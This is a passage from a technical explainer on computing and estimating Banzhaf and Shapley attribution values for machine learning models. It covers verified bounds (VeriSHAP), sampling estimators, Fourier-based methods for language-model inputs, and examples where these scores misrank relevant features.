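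*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) credits Shi and colleagues with compiling binary neural networks in 2020, but warns that the compilation itself can require a lot of computation.

### Bounding many coalitions at once

*Verified SHAP* takes a different approach, which works for ordinary networks with real-valued weights. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, uses techniques from neural network verification, a field that proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. For one feature i, it works as follows:

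1. Put all the coalitions of the other features into one group, called a *branch*.
2. Find a lower and an upper bound on i's marginal contribution that hold for every coalition in the branch.
3. Multiply both bounds by the branch's total Shapley weight, and add up the results over all branches. The exact Shapley value lies between the two sums.
4. Choose the branch that contributes most to the gap between the sums. Split it into the coalitions that contain some feature j and those that don't.
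5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two sums are close enough, or equal.

To find the bounds, VeriSHAP lets each undecided feature be partly present. With a fixed baseline, a feature that is 30% present takes a value 30% of the way from its baseline value to its actual value. The algorithm then bounds the neurons' outputs layer by layer, most simply by computing a separate interval for each neuron. The lower end of the interval for a weighted sum, for instance, uses the lowest value of each positively weighted input and the highest value of each negatively weighted input.

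These intervals quickly become too wide because they do not reflect that several neurons depend on the same inputs. VeriSHAP therefore uses CROWN-IBP, which also bounds the output by linear functions of the inputs. Such linear methods add no error where the network is linear. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so a branch needs no more splitting once all its coalitions fall within one piece.

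For example, suppose a network has three inputs and a single ReLU neuron that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), and we want to explain the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. For feature 1, the algorithm can first split on feature 2. If feature 2 is present, the neuron's sum is never negative, so adding feature 1 raises the output by 1. If feature 2 is absent, the contribution lies between 0 and 1, so the algorithm splits again on feature 3.

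| Branch | Contribution of feature 1 | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 present | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 absent, 3 present | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 and 3 absent | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Value of feature 1 | | 2/3 | 3/4 |

After the first split, the bounds on the Shapley value are 1/2 and 1. After the second, both bounds are 2/3. The algorithm needed three branches to cover four coalitions here, but with more features a single branch can cover billions.

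The full version saves work by scoring all the features together. It bounds v on each branch, rather than a single feature's marginal contribution, and processes thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor.

### What VeriSHAP could and could not solve

The researchers tested VeriSHAP on small networks trained on public datasets, using marginal removal with 100 reference rows and a ten-minute time limit. They compared it with a program that lists all coalitions, taken from the widely used SHAP library. The table gives median times over ten predictions. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

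| Dataset | Features | Listing all coalitions | VeriSHAP within 10% | VeriSHAP within 1% | VeriSHAP exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | Out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | Out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | Out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
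| Steel faults | 27 | Out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | Not finished |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | Not finished |
| Annealing | 38 | Out of memory | 269 s | Not finished | Not finished |
| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not finished | Not finished |

The exact results are less impressive than they look, because the listing program ran out of memory rather than time. The car dataset has about 34 million coalitions, so listing them with 100 reference rows means running the network 3.4 billion times. The network has fewer than 2,000 weights, and a graphics processor can do trillions of multiplications per second, so a program that processed the coalitions in batches and kept only running totals should finish within minutes.

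The bounds for larger inputs are a more important advance. Listing every coalition for the sonar network would take about a thousand years at ten trillion multiplications per second, but VeriSHAP got within 10% in 13 seconds.

VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds for three datasets: Hepatitis C with 28 features, Lung Cancer with 56 and Online News with 58. Neither the number of features nor the size of the network explains these failures. VeriSHAP found tight bounds for the sonar data, which has 60 features and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, while the lung cancer network has two hidden layers of only four neurons each.

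The width of the first bounds, before any splitting, is a better guide. Its correlation with the number of branches needed to get within 10% was 0.956 on a logarithmic scale, so a user can tell early on whether a network is likely to be difficult.

The time needed to compute exact values seems to depend more on the shape of the function a network computes than on its number of weights. On the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to network size, even with tens of thousands of hidden neurons. Replacing the ReLU neurons with tanh neurons increased the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds, probably because a tanh network has no exactly linear pieces.

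#### The digit image

VeriSHAP also computed exact Shapley values for an image of a handwritten 2 in 34 seconds. The values measured how much each part of the image contributed to a convolutional digit classifier's score for the digit 4. The researchers divided the image's 784 pixels into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, called *superpixels*, which gave 64 players and about 2 × 10^19 coalitions.

This case was easy because the network's output was the same for many coalitions, and CROWN-IBP detected this. The choice of baseline probably explains much of that sameness. Absent patches were set to zero, which normally means black in this dataset, and much of a digit image is already black. Replacing a black patch with black changes nothing, so the patch is a null player. If only 25 of the 64 patches contained ink, for instance, there would be about 34 million different images to consider. The result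 does not imply that every game with 64 players can be solved in 34 seconds.

### The same branches with Banzhaf weights

Switching VeriSHAP to Banzhaf values would change only the weights. Suppose a branch fixes s of the features other than i, and r of those s are present. Its total Shapley weight is

1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)].

The Banzhaf weight of a branch that fixes s features is 2^(−s), because each fixed feature halves the number of coalitions in the branch and every coalition has the same weight. With ten fixed features, the Banzhaf weight is 1/1,024 regardless of which are present, while the Shapley weight is 1/11 if all ten are present and 1/2,772 if five are present and five absent.

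The version that scores all features together needs a similar change. Feature i's Banzhaf value is the average of v over coalitions that contain i, minus the average over those that don't. Let s now be the number of features the branch fixes, including i if it is fixed. If i is fixed, the branch's bounds on v get weight 2^(1−s), with a plus sign if i is present and a minus sign if it is absent. If i is not fixed, the branch widens the bounds on i's value in each direction by 2^(−s) times the gap between the branch's upper and lower bounds on v.

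The bounds on v don't depend on the weights, so a single run could compute both Shapley and Banzhaf values by keeping two sets of running totals. All the weights are positive, so the Shapley bounds meet only when every branch has an exact value, and the Banzhaf bounds then meet too. The runs that gave exact Shapley values for five tabular datasets and the digit image could therefore also have given exact Banzhaf values, with almost no extra computation.

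This doesn't apply to runs that stop early. For any ten features, the branch where all ten are present and the branch where all ten are absent together have 18% of the Shapley weight, but only 0.2% of the Banzhaf weight. The Shapley bounds will therefore tighten much more than the Banzhaf bounds if VeriSHAP can resolve those two branches quickly, but the Banzhaf bounds will be tighter if those are the difficult branches. For Banzhaf values, the algorithm should also use Banzhaf weights to choose which branch to split.

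There appears to be no published test of a Banzhaf version. *Verified SHAP* mentions other attribution indices only as future work. A test would take few resources and would show whether Banzhaf values are also manageable with 60 features.

### How far this is from real inputs

Many common inputs have far more features than any of these cases.

| Input | Players | Coalitions, roughly |
|---|---|---|
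| Car data, solved exactly | 25 | 3 × 10^7 |
| Sonar data, bounded within 10% | 60 | 10^18 |
| Digit image in patches, solved exactly | 64 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Digit image in pixels | 784 | 10^236 |
| Text of 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | 10^1,204 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 10^45,313 |

The last row counts three colour values for each pixel. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.

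Faster computers will not close this gap by themselves. Each extra player doubles the number of coalitions, so a computer a thousand times faster could list all coalitions for only about ten more players. VeriSHAP can do better than listing every coalition if each branch covers very many of them. Its researchers expect it to improve as verification methods do. On three small datasets, they found that nearly all the excess width of the first bounds came from the bounding method rather than from allowing features to be partly present. But exact values for a full-resolution image would still require the network to behave very simply over enormous sets of coalitions.

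The usual way to make large inputs manageable is to group them, as with the digit image. When the image is divided into 64 patches of about 12 pixels each, all the pixels in a patch are present or absent together. The scores therefore measure the effect of removing whole patches rather than individual pixels, and they leave out every coalition that contains only part of a patch.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if four particular pixels are all present. Each pixel has a Banzhaf value of 1/8. If we merge the first two pixels and leave the others separate, the merged player has a value of 1/4, the sum of the two, as 2-efficiency requires. But if we also merge the other two pixels, each pair has a value of 1/2. The first pair's score has doubled, although the pair and the classifier are the same. So a patch's score is not generally the sum of its pixels' scores in the original game, and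 dividing it by the number of pixels does not recover them.

For many purposes, scoring groups of inputs is more useful than scoring each input separately. A doctor looking at a scan probably wants to know which region mattered, not which pixel. Someone checking a language model's answer may care more about which paragraph of a document the model relied on than about single tokens. Ten paragraphs form 1,024 coalitions, so at one second per run, computing the exact Banzhaf values would take about 17 minutes. With 20 paragraphs, it would take about 12 days. The groups should follow divisions that mean something to the reader, and any report of the scores should describe the groups.

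## How accurately can Banzhaf values be estimated by sampling?

When a model has no structure that makes exact counting feasible, we can estimate its Banzhaf values from a random sample of coalitions. Most of the computation goes into evaluating v, since each evaluation takes at least one run of the model or, if the players are training examples, a training run. Researchers therefore compare estimators by their error for a given number of evaluations.

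### Three estimators

*Simple Monte Carlo* scores each player separately:

1. Flip a fair coin for every player other than i, and let S contain those whose coin lands heads.
2. Evaluate v(S with i) and v(S), and record the difference.
3. Repeat, and average the differences.

Each difference takes two evaluations and counts toward only one player's score, so with 20n evaluations, each score is an average of just ten differences.

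*Maximum sample reuse*, which Wang and Jia introduced, uses every evaluation for every player:

1. Flip a coin for all n players and evaluate v once on the resulting coalition. Do this m times.
2. For each player i, average v over the sampled coalitions that contain i, and subtract its average over those that don't.

*Kernel Banzhaf*, the method of Liu and colleagues, fits a linear model to the sample:

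1. Draw a coalition by coin flips, and evaluate v on it and on its complement, the coalition of all the other players.
2. Describe each coalition by n numbers, +1/2 for each player present and −1/2 for each player absent.
3. Find the n coefficients that best predict v from these numbers by least squares. They are the estimated Banzhaf values.

Suppose we sample the coalitions AB, AC and A, with their complements C, B and BC, for the voting rule [3; 2, 1, 1]. Of these, only AB and AC win. The true Banzhaf values are 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Sample reuse estimates them as 2/3, 0 and 0, while Kernel Banzhaf estimates 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Both methods give the exact values if we add the remaining pair, ABC and the empty coalition.

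### Why a linear fit gives the Banzhaf values

Let z_i be +1/2 if player i is in the coalition and −1/2 if not. We choose the constant c and the coefficients x_1, …, x_n to minimize the total squared error between c + x_1z_1 + … + x_nz_n and v over all 2^n coalitions.

At the minimum, the errors multiplied by z_i must add up to zero for every i. Over all coalitions, z_i adds up to zero, and so does z_i × z_j for two different players, because they have the same sign in half of the coalitions and opposite signs in the other half. The square of z_i is always 1/4, so it adds up to 2^(n−2). All the other unknowns therefore drop out of the condition for x_i, which leaves

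x_i = (sum of z_i × v(S) over all S) / 2^(n−2) = [sum of v over coalitions with i − sum of v over coalitions without i] / 2^(n−1).

If we match each coalition without i to the same coalition with i added, the right-hand side becomes the average marginal contribution of i, which is its Banzhaf value.

This regression is the older result that Marichal and Mathonet recall, although Liu and colleagues present it as new. The newer idea is to solve the regression on a small sample. Kernel Banzhaf leaves out the constant c, which does not affect the other coefficients when all coalitions are included.

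### Why plain reuse fails for Shapley values

The same samples can be reused for every player because each coalition is drawn by flipping a fair coin for each player. Among the sampled coalitions that contain player i, every subset of the other players is equally likely, and the same holds among those that don't contain i.

No sampling scheme does this for Shapley values. With three players, the Shapley weight is 1/3 when a player joins nobody or both others, and 1/6 when it joins either one alone. The coalition {A} therefore needs weight 1/3 in the average over coalitions with A, but 1/6 in the average over coalitions without B, so B must be absent twice as often as A is present. The coalition {A, C} needs weights 1/6 and 1/3 in the same two averages, so A must be present twice as often as B is absent, which contradicts the first requirement.

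Wang and Jia prove the general result, but their claim that it covers every data value except Banzhaf is slightly too strong. Plain reuse also works for weighted Banzhaf values if we replace the fair coin with one that lands heads with the chosen probability.

Shapley estimators can still reuse every evaluation if they multiply each one by a correction factor. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* gives the formula for all semivalues. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove that the number of evaluations needed grows at the same rate for Shapley and Banzhaf values if the coalition sizes are well chosen. Sampling efficiency is therefore a weaker argument for Banzhaf values than it was when Wang and Jia wrote.

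### What the sample bounds assume

For a fixed chance of failure, the published bounds have the following orders of magnitude.

| Estimator | Evaluations needed | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Monte Carlo | (n/e²) log n | No score is off by more than e | v lies between 0 and 1 |
| Sample reuse | (1/e²) log n | No score is off by more than e | v lies between 0 and 1 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | n log n + n/ε | Squared errors add up to at most εγ times the sum of the squared values | None on v, but γ may be large |

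Wang and Jia proved bounds on the number of evaluations that simple Monte Carlo and sample reuse need to estimate Banzhaf values. Sample reuse reduces this number by a factor of n, the number of players, because it doesn't need a separate sample for each player. They also proved that any method needs at least on the order of 1/ε evaluations, where ε is the allowed error.

If we instead limit the square root of the summed squared errors to e, their bound for sample reuse becomes (n/e²) log n. Li and colleagues remove the log n factor for a close variant by bounding all the errors together rather than one at a time.

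In the bound for Kernel Banzhaf, γ is the squared error of the best fit divided by the squared size of the fit itself. If the fit is perfect, γ is 0 and the method recovers the exact values once the sample determines all the coefficients. Because the regression has no constant term, γ also includes the average level of v, so it can be large even for a perfectly additive model. An example is an additive model that predicts house prices of around 300,000 and whose features each move the price by a few thousand. Liu and colleagues found a median γ of about 100 on the datasets small enough to compute it, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their models were far from additive.

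The average level does not affect the estimates, because it cancels between a coalition and its complement. The bound is therefore very pessimistic. With γ = 100, a relative squared error of 0.01 and a 50% chance of failure, it requires about 20,000n evaluations, before multiplying by its unstated constant factor.

### The better bound came with the larger error

Liu and colleagues tested the three estimators on tree models for eight datasets. They could compute the exact Banzhaf values for these models with the fast algorithm for trees. Each estimator used 20n evaluations. The table gives the median, over 50 runs, of the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values.

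| Dataset | Features | Simple Monte Carlo | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | Below 0.0001 |
| BRCA | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
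| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

After taking square roots, typical errors on the 241-feature dataset are about 24% for sample reuse, 12% for simple Monte Carlo and 3.5% for Kernel Banzhaf. Sample reuse did worse than simple Monte Carlo on all eight datasets, although its worst-case bound is better by a factor of n.

The reason is clear in a perfectly additive model, where each feature's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so simple Monte Carlo makes no error. Sample reuse compares coalitions that differ in many features besides i, and the effects of those features cancel only on average. Its expected relative squared error on such a model is (n − 1)/m, which is just under 0.05 for m = 20n. Most of the errors in the table are close to this, so these models were probably close to additive. Kernel Banzhaf does well because its regression accounts for the other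 features' additive effects instead of treating them as noise.

Sample reuse is more accurate than simple Monte Carlo when the variance of a player's marginal contribution across coalitions is more than about 2/n times the variance of v. In a test by Wang and Jia with ten training examples, where v was the accuracy of a logistic regression, the error of sample reuse fell much faster than that of simple Monte Carlo.

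Liu and colleagues also added random noise to v, as happens when absent features take random values. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise levels, and sample reuse matched it at high ones. Simple Monte Carlo was the least accurate at every level, probably because each difference contains the noise of two evaluations and few differences are averaged for each player.

Pairing each sampled subset with its complement also improved Kernel Banzhaf in their tests. In the Fourier expansion, switching to the complement reverses the sign of every product of an odd number of inputs and leaves the others unchanged, so constants and interactions between two features cancel. But each complement requires another evaluation, and Li and colleagues show that pairing can increase the error of estimators that use weighted averages instead of a regression. Pairing is guaranteed to help these estimators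 if v never changes sign. Much of the benefit in that case comes from cancelling the average level of v, which their algorithm, Adalina, does with less computation by subtracting the sample average.

### When the values themselves are small

A small absolute error can be large relative to the value being estimated. In a simple majority of 1,001 inputs, each input has a Banzhaf value of 0.0252. With 10,000 evaluations, sample reuse has a typical error of 0.01, which is 40% of that value. The highest of the 1,001 estimates would be close to 0.06 and the lowest slightly below 0, so a ranking would appear to show clear differences in influence among identical inputs.

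A typical error of 10% means the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0025. For simple Monte Carlo, each difference is 1 with probability 0.0252 and 0 otherwise, so we need about 3,860 differences for each input. For sample reuse, the output is 1 in about half of the sampled coalitions, whether or not they contain i, so the standard deviation with m coalitions is close to 1/√m. To bring this down to 0.0025, we need about 157,000 coalitions.

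| Estimator | Evaluations for a typical error of 10% on all 1,001 inputs |
|---|---|
| Simple Monte Carlo | 7.7 million |
| Sample reuse | 157,000 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | About 116,000 |

To be 95% sure that a given input's estimate is within 10%, we need about four times as many samples. For a majority vote, the worst-case bounds rank simple Monte Carlo and sample reuse correctly, because an input's marginal contribution is usually 0 and occasionally 1. Kernel Banzhaf is only slightly more accurate than sample reuse, because the best linear fit explains only 64% of the vote's variance. Kernel Banzhaf also evaluates the complement of each sampled coalition, but this adds no information when the number of inputs is odd, because the complement of a winning coalition then always loses.

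Sampling is even less accurate for long conjunctions. If a rule needs all of 20 particular features, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/524,288. After 10,000 differences, simple Monte Carlo still has a 98% chance of having found no pivotal coalition for a given feature. The estimate would then be 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores, so a report of a 0 estimate should include the number of samples. Reducing the error to 10% of the true value would take about 52 million differences per feature.

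### Correcting a simpler model

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* combines regression with sample reuse. The method fits a simpler function f to the sampled values of v and computes the Banzhaf values of f exactly. It then estimates the Banzhaf values of v − f by sample reuse and adds the two sets of values. Because the Banzhaf value is linear, the result is correct on average, provided that the coalitions used for the correction were not used to fit f. To ensure this, the method splits the sample into ten parts and uses each part to estimate the correction for a function fitted to the other nine.

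The sampling error now depends on v − f instead of v, so a better fit improves the estimate. The function f can be anything whose Banzhaf values are easy to compute, including boosted trees. With 40n evaluations on datasets of at least 30 features, the mean relative squared error for Banzhaf values was 0.00006 using trees and 0.00015 using a linear f. The best earlier method with a reported mean had an error of 0.051.

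The paper's headline figure, an error 390 times lower than the best earlier estimator's, is an average over 12 kinds of semivalue. For Banzhaf values, the relevant comparison is with the linear version, which builds on Kernel Banzhaf, and the trees' error was about 2.4 times lower. The models being explained were also random forests, which boosted trees should fit unusually well. On smaller datasets, where the researchers explained neural networks and computed exact values by listing all coalitions, the average improvement over earlier methods was still 243-fold.

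Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that the main error term has the same form for sample reuse, regression and regression adjustment. It depends only on how the method samples coalitions and how well a simpler function, chosen explicitly or implied by the method, fits v. Their estimator uses a pilot sample to decide how to sample coalitions, then draws new coalitions and uses them to choose the simpler function. It had lower errors than existing methods in their tests.

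Adalina is designed for larger inputs because its memory use grows only linearly with n. Li and colleagues tested it on boosted trees with up to 3,072 features, again using exact tree values as the reference. It performed consistently well for Banzhaf values, but they compared it only with methods that use equally little memory, which excluded Kernel Banzhaf.

### Inputs to language models

For language models, researchers usually mask the words not in S. If the model classifies text, v(S) is its score for a class. If it generates an answer, v(S) measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked text. Researchers can't compute exact Banzhaf values for hundreds of words, so they have to judge the accuracy of their estimates in other ways.

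Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handle inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients of v are large. Their method works in three steps:

1. Choose the masks in a regular pattern, so that the results reveal sums of groups of coefficients. Most groups then contain at most one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the pattern with certain words switched between masked and unmasked. This reverses the sign of some coefficients, and the sequence of signs identifies the large one. An error-correcting code makes this step robust to noise.
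3. Subtract the coefficients found so far, and look for others that they had obscured.

Each word's Banzhaf value is twice its degree-one coefficient, apart from a sign that depends on convention. The other coefficients describe interactions, such as the one that makes "never fails" positive although each word sounds negative on its own. SPEX can fail if v has many coefficients of similar size, and it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs.

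*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs. It fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on random masks, then reads the Fourier coefficients off the trees. Trees suit this task because the interactions are usually nested. In tests on film reviews and image captions, dropping one member from one of the strongest interactions left another of the strongest more than 80% of the time. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The largest inputs had 256 to 512 words, and the number of runs was between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, or about 9,000 to 37,000 for 512 words.

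The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers measure accuracy mainly by predicting v on new random masks, 10,000 per input for SPEX and 1,000 for ProxySPEX. They report R², the share of the variance in v that the predictions explain. This test suits Banzhaf values because random masks weight every coalition equally. It also limits the error in the Banzhaf values, since by the least-squares property their squared errors add up to at most four times the mean squared error of the predictions.

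That limit can be loose, so a high R² shows that the fitted function is accurate overall, but not that each word's score is. If R² is 0.9 and the additive part of v accounts for half of v's variance, the relative squared error of the Banzhaf values could be as high as 0.2, which is a typical error of about 45%.

The reported advantage of these methods is also weak evidence of how accurately they estimate Banzhaf values. ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. But the exact Banzhaf values are the best linear fit to the model's outputs on randomly masked texts, so no other set of one score per word can predict those outputs better. The gap therefore largely reflects interactions that individual scores cannot express. This test also puts Shapley values at a disadvantage, because they give much more weight to nearly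 complete and nearly empty texts than Banzhaf values do.

Two other tests don't depend on random masks. In one, researchers removed the words that a method ranked as most influential and measured how much the output changed. Removing the words chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by methods that score words individually. In the other, Kang and colleagues compared the interactions SPEX found with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. SPEX recovered more of these than other interaction methods did, although the sentences a reader needs may not be the ones the model used.

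ProxySPEX is probably better for long texts when only a few model runs are possible. For Shapley values, it was more accurate than the standard regression method, Kernel SHAP, with up to about 5n runs, but less accurate with more. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients of the fitted trees, so its errors may not shrink to zero as the sample grows. Regression adjustment does not have this limitation, which makes it safer when tens of runs per word are possible.

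## Can a Banzhaf value misstate what a model uses?

Yes. A Banzhaf value is an average, so a feature can decide a prediction and still score zero. A reader would probably want scores to pass three tests:

- A feature that the model never uses scores zero.
- A feature whose change can alter the decision does not score zero.
- More important features get larger scores.

Banzhaf and Shapley values pass the first test under some removal rules but can fail the other two. They often fail on the same examples because the failures come from the value function or from averaging, and the two methods share both.

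### Counting changes in a classifier

Datta, Datta and colleagues proposed an early measure of this kind in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015). They start with a set of profiles, such as users described by gender, age and language, and a yes-or-no label for each. A feature's score is the number of times changing only that feature changes the label. They say the score equals the raw Banzhaf index if every feature has two values and the data contain every possible profile. More exactly, it is then twice the Boolean difference count, so upward and downward changes cannot cancel. The score therefore passes the first two tests on complete data.

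Datta and colleagues derive the measure from axioms. One is that renaming a feature's values, for example swapping the codes for "male" and "female", leaves every score unchanged. They show that this symmetry is incompatible with additivity, which requires scores to add when rules are added. By symmetry, a feature has the same score in every rule that outputs yes for exactly one profile. Adding one such rule for each value of the feature, with the rest of the profile fixed, gives a rule that does not depend on the feature. The equal scores must therefore sum to zero, so each is zero. Every rule is a sum of one-profile rules, so every score would be zero. They therefore replace additivity with a weaker condition, and their measure is then the only one that satisfies the axioms, up to a constant factor. The Banzhaf value satisfies additivity but not the symmetry, since its sign flips when we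 swap "present" and "absent".

The measure also does well on the third test for linear classifiers. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature with a larger absolute weight never scores lower than one with a smaller absolute weight. But raising a feature's weight can lower its score. For the rule "w times x is at least q", the score is highest at w = 2q, where the rule holds for half the inputs. At w = 4q, the score is a quarter lower. So the scores rank the features within one linear classifier correctly, but are a poor guide to how a feature's weight differs between two classifiers.

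To test their measure, Datta and colleagues simulated 1,200 web users with 12 different profiles and collected 32,451 Google ads. The highest score was 0.167, for the influence of language on a Spanish-language ad that Google showed only to users who had set their language to Spanish. The average score for language was 0.033. The measure picked out an obvious case, which is encouraging but a weak test. The researchers also chose the profiles themselves, whereas ordinary data may contain no two people who differ only in a given feature. That feature then scores zero even if the model uses it.

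### Words that matter only together

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* that one score per feature hides joint effects. In their example, a classifier rates a review that calls a film "not a bad movie" as positive, but would rate it negative if either "not" or "bad" were missing. Yet LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, gives both words strongly negative scores.

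In a toy version, the output is 1 if the text contains both words or neither, and −1 if it contains only one. This is a parity function in another coding, so both words have a Banzhaf value of 0.

Patel and colleagues instead use the *Banzhaf interaction index*. For features i and j, it averages the following quantity over all coalitions S of the other features:

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

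In the toy version this is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the joint effect is visible. Larger groups have a similar alternating sum. Patel and colleagues prove that no other index satisfies their four axioms, which include symmetry and an extension of 2-efficiency. Another axiom requires a group's score to rise if its joint contribution rises for some coalitions and falls for none. The drawback is that explanations become long, since 20 features form 190 pairs.

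### When every score is zero

Naudot and colleagues check both values against a list of principles. Both fail *success*, which requires at least one non-zero score unless every coalition is worth 0, and *counterfactuality*, which requires each score to have the same sign as the feature's leave-one-out score.

One of their counterexamples has three features. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains one or two of them, and 0 if it contains none or all three. Adding a feature changes the value by +1 if both others are absent, by 0 if one is present and by −1 if both are. Each feature's Banzhaf value is therefore (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0. The Shapley values are also 0, because the +1 and −1 have equal Shapley weights. But removing any one feature from the full set changes the output from 0 to 1.

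Banzhaf values can all be zero even when the prediction differs from v(∅), as with the parity of three inputs. Shapley values have a small advantage here because they sum to that difference (the efficiency property), so they cannot all be zero.

Naudot and colleagues prove that Banzhaf and Shapley values both satisfy success in monotone games. For counterfactuality, every added feature must strictly raise the output. Only leave-one-out satisfies counterfactuality in all games, but this is not always an advantage. Patel and colleagues describe a loan applicant with a low income and high debts, where correcting either problem alone would not change the rejection. Leave-one-out gives both features zero. If either problem is enough for a rejection, Banzhaf and Shapley values give each feature 1/2, which is more sensible.

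### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Banzhaf and Shapley values both give zero to a null player, so an unused feature scores zero under baseline or marginal removal. Under conditional removal, an unused feature can get a nonzero score. In the earlier example, the model outputs feature 1 and ignores an identical feature 2, yet each feature scored 1/4.

The two features need not be identical. If they agree in only 90% of cases, regardless of feature 1's value, the value of feature 2 alone falls from 1 to 0.9. Banzhaf and Shapley then both give feature 1 a score of 0.3 and feature 2 a score of 0.2.

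When many features are related, the one the model uses can have a Banzhaf value close to zero. If a model uses only feature 1 and ignores nine exact copies of it, knowing any one of the ten features is enough to determine the output. Each of the ten has a Shapley value of 0.05 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.001. Neither method distinguishes the feature the model uses from its copies, and the Banzhaf value also makes that feature look negligible.

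### Relevant features that score zero

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have published models for which exact SHAP scores fail the second and third tests, even when the features are independent. They judge importance by logic. A set of features is *sufficient* for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set within it is sufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The model may still use an irrelevant feature, because that feature may matter for other inputs.

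Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example with two features.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, v is 3/4 for the empty coalition, 5/4 for feature 2 alone, and 1 whenever feature 1 is present. Feature 1 raises v by 1/4 when it joins the empty coalition and lowers it by 1/4 when it joins feature 2, so its Banzhaf value is 0. Feature 2 has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Banzhaf and Shapley values are always equal when there are two features, so both methods give the irrelevant feature the higher score here.

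Banzhaf values can also misstate what a model with three features uses. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) lists the marginal contributions for a decision tree, from which we can calculate the Banzhaf values.

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | −1/48 |
| 2 | No | 1/12 | 1/16 |
| 3 | No | −1/2 | −25/48 |

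The relevant feature's Banzhaf value is not exactly zero, but it is still the smallest in size.

The 2026 paper describes the same failure in a continuous regression model, so the failure isn't limited to classifiers like this tree, where averaging the class numbers (0, 1, 4 and 7) is often meaningless. It can also occur with a fixed baseline. The 2025 paper gives an example of a model that outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1, and otherwise outputs twice feature 2. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the relevant feature 1 scores 0 and the irrelevant feature 2 scores 1.

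### Scoring sufficiency instead

The repair proposed in 2025 keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's repaired Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The same is true of the Banzhaf value with this value function. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. Both values give every coalition a positive weight, so a feature scores zero only if all its marginal contributions are 0.

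This draws on the Banzhaf value's origins in voting. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed treating a sufficient set as a winning coalition and measuring a feature's importance by its chance of being critical to one. They adapted the Banzhaf index and several other voting indices for this purpose.

If a monotone yes-or-no model predicts yes, the least favourable values for the absent features are all 0. A set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when the output stays at yes with every absent feature set to 0. This means the ordinary Banzhaf value with an all-zeros baseline is already the repaired score, and it is zero only for irrelevant features. If the model predicts no, a baseline of ones gives the same result with the sign reversed.

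For other models, the repaired values can be hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired Shapley values is NP-hard on deterministic, decomposable circuits, where the ordinary ones take polynomial time. Their proof also works for repaired Banzhaf values, because checking whether a feature's score is zero would show whether the feature is relevant, and deciding relevance is itself hard on these circuits.

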